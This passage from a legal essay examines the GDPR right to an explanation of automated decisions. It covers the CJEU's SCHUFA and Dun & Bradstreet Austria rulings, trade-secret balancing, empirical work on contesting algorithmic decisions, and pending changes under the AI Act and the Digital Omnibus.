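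A single driver could not have discovered this pattern from his own file, which supports the view that individual rights deal poorly with group harm. Edwards and Veale had also thought it unlikely that individuals could coordinate their requests to expose unfair algorithms, but these drivers did so, with a great deal of help. A non-profit organisation, Worker Info Exchange, made the requests for them, and getting replies often required complaints to regulators and legal representation. Each reply contained about 40 to 45 files, which researchers had to clean and combine. The useful material was raw data on trips and payments, not an account of the logic behind Uber's prices.

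An explanation can still be necessary for redress, even if it is not sufficient. If the missed payment in the invented credit example is an error, the applicant has to learn that it led to the refusal before she knows that it is worth disputing. She then needs proof that she paid, someone with the authority to change the result and a rule that obliges the lender to correct it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats explanations as a basis for contesting decisions, and adds that success depends on other conditions, such as legal guardrails. Edwards and Veale come close to this view in their follow-up, where they call a right to explanation "a good place to start".

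Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, tried to measure what else people need. He examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, its outputs or comparable cases. In the 120 disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this does not show that evidence caused the successes, since stronger cases may attract better lawyers and more disclosure. He coded all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, also counted challengers as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure partly reflects how strong their case already was. In all six disputes with online platforms, the challengers had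 full access to evidence about the algorithm but still lost, because American law gave the platforms immunity.

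## What the Court of Justice decided in the Dun & Bradstreet case

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It rejected the argument that, when a loan is refused, the credit agency has only supplied a score and the lender has made the decision.

### When a score is a decision

A woman known in the case as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

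The CJEU considered each condition in Article 22(1). It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. On the effects, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

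The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ any information about the logic of her score, and the bank generally would not have that information. The German Federal Court of Justice had left this gap open in its 2014 SCHUFA judgment.

The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid these duties by pointing to a human who takes the final step. But the result rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023). If a lender often approves people with low scores after looking at their income and savings, the score may not count as a decision, and an applicant will seldom know how much weight the lender gave it. The argument about a gap is also weaker when one organisation both produces and uses the score, because it has the information itself.

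### The refusal of a phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes the information but not what it must contain. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

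CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming that anything beyond what it had already sent was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify its refusal. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but she could not understand from this how it had arrived at the score.

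That decision became final, but the agency sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that CK had already received enough. She challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency still owed her. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
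- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

To let CK check these items, the expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A check was justified because the information sent to CK suggested that she had very good credit standing, while the operator had refused her as a credit risk. The Vienna court suspected that the agency had described something other than the profile it had used, and it asked the Court of Justice how much Article 15(1)(h) entitled her to know.

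### From "meaningful information" to a right to an explanation

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful" and, like Selbst and Powles, compared its translations. The French, Dutch and Portuguese texts emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The German and English words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, which undermines the view that "meaningful" means only "intelligible to a layperson".

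The Court interpreted "logic involved" just as broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

The Court next considered the surrounding provisions and repeated that the right of access in Article 15 "forms a whole" with the notice duties in Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues had used the same connection to limit Article 15 to system-level explanations, but the Court did not draw that conclusion. It held that information about automated decisions is also subject to Article 12(1), which requires controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

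The Court based its interpretation on the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) where a decision is solely automated, which is to let people effectively use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. It reasoned that those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. Citing Recital 71, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced about her.

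This is close to the functional test. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges rule, wrote that "meaningful information" must be "understood functionally" and cited Selbst and Powles for the point (Richard de la Tour, 2024). The judges cited no scholars, but they adopted his sentence about a genuine right to an explanation almost word for word.

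The Court's reasoning also contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's later argument that the information does not have to help people contest decisions. But the judgment is consistent with one of the original arguments that no such right exists, which was that a recital cannot create one. The Court based the right on Article 15 and used Recital 71 only to interpret that article. Wachter and colleagues had thought this possible but unlikely.

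The Court's formal answer to the Vienna court is less explicit than its reasoning. It requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a specific result, but does not repeat that the result itself needs an explanation. A defender of the no-right position could rely on that omission, but the reading would be strained. The words "actually applied" refer to something the controller has already done with one person's data, and the Court states plainly in its reasoning that this person must be able to understand why the result was reached.

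### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that a controller cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. Neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation, so a printout of a neural network's parameters would fail. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The Court took much of this from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, under which controllers should find simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. The Court did not repeat the guidelines' statement that Article 15 does not require an explanation of a particular decision.

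The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended this kind of counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make it compulsory, and left the national court to decide what would be enough.

For the invented lender, that could mean telling the applicant that she would have received the loan without the missed payment, or with more years at her address. A bare list of factors is a harder case. It would let her understand which of her personal data the lender used, as the Court required in one paragraph, but not what caused the refusal. It therefore falls short of the Court's statement that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it.

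The judges did not address the expert's four items individually, but their reasoning covers some of them. CK is entitled to her personal data under the opening words of Article 15(1), which let people check that their data are correct. Disclosing the formula alone would not be enough, and the Court quoted the guidelines' view that controllers need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The reasoning does not settle whether the agency must disclose the values and intervals. They could help CK see which changes would have mattered, but the agency might be able to tell her that more simply.

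Richard de la Tour thought that the explanation should also describe how the controller weighted its criteria, and that it should be complete enough for the data subject to confirm that the method described really led to the result. The Court adopted neither requirement. It did hold that the agency must explain how it arrived at the profile it had actually used, and why this differed from the favourable result it had sent to CK. She therefore has a right to a true explanation, but the Court did not say that she must receive enough information to check whether it is true.

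An explanation limited to CK's own data would also not meet Selbst and Powles's minimum for discrimination claims. The expert's list of other people's scores might have helped, but it raised a separate problem about those people's privacy.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the start, and the Austrian data protection act supported this defence by generally denying people a right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) precludes such a rule. EU law requires the competing rights to be balanced in each case, so a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

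A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the data subject may see. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court also relied on Recital 63, under which these interests should not lead to a refusal of all information.

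The controller no longer has the final say over what it may keep secret. This weakens national precedents that protected scoring formulas and weights as a category, but applicants will not necessarily see them. The Court's procedure resembles the third-party audits that Wachter and colleagues had recommended, but it applies only in individual disputes. Its main drawback, which the Vienna court had already recognised, is that the person affected may be unable to check the explanation or challenge it properly if only a judge sees the details.

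Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon because he thought people have no right to technical information they would need expertise to understand. That is plausible for source code and long formulas, but less convincing for a short scorecard like the invented lender's, where the information that would help the applicant most is also what a competitor would want.

### What happens to Edwards and Veale's doubts

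The ruling resolves Edwards and Veale's doubt about the scope of Article 15 in favour of data subjects. It does much less to answer their worry about the transparency fallacy, as CK's case shows. She won a final decision in October 2019. More than five years later, after an enforcement dispute, an expert report and a reference to the Court of Justice, she was still waiting for an explanation of why she had been refused a €10 phone contract. The ruling did not give her the contract, and it left the court in Vienna to decide what information she should receive.

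The Court also did not consider harms to groups, or the risk that a correct counterfactual misleads someone when the model behaves irregularly. It had no reason to, because the questions before it concerned one person's access to information about one score.

The judgment also leaves open whether the right covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Edwards and Veale had relied on the words "at least" to bring such decisions within Article 15(1)(h), but the CJEU limited both the question and its answer to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1). The SCHUFA ruling brings some apparently human decisions into that category, but only when the human draws strongly on an automated result. If a loan officer treats a score as one consideration among several, neither judgment settles whether the applicant can demand an explanation of the score.

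### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 could help that applicant. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would matter most for decisions outside Article 15 of the GDPR.

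Under the original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. Parliament approved a package of amendments in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Because Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, the original date does not by itself show that applicants can already rely on it.

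The GDPR has not yet changed, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, could affect the right indirectly. It would amend Article 22 to let a controller treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is how the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA case. The change would permit more automated decisions but would not in itself remove the right to have them explained.

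The Commission also wants to let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. This could matter more in practice, because people often want an explanation to use in a dispute about a loan or a job. Turki (2026) reported in November, on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, that a study published by the European Trade Union Institute had concluded that the package would weaken workers' data protection rights.

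The outcome is still uncertain. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' early compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22, but a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covered that article again. In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin once Parliament adopts its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.
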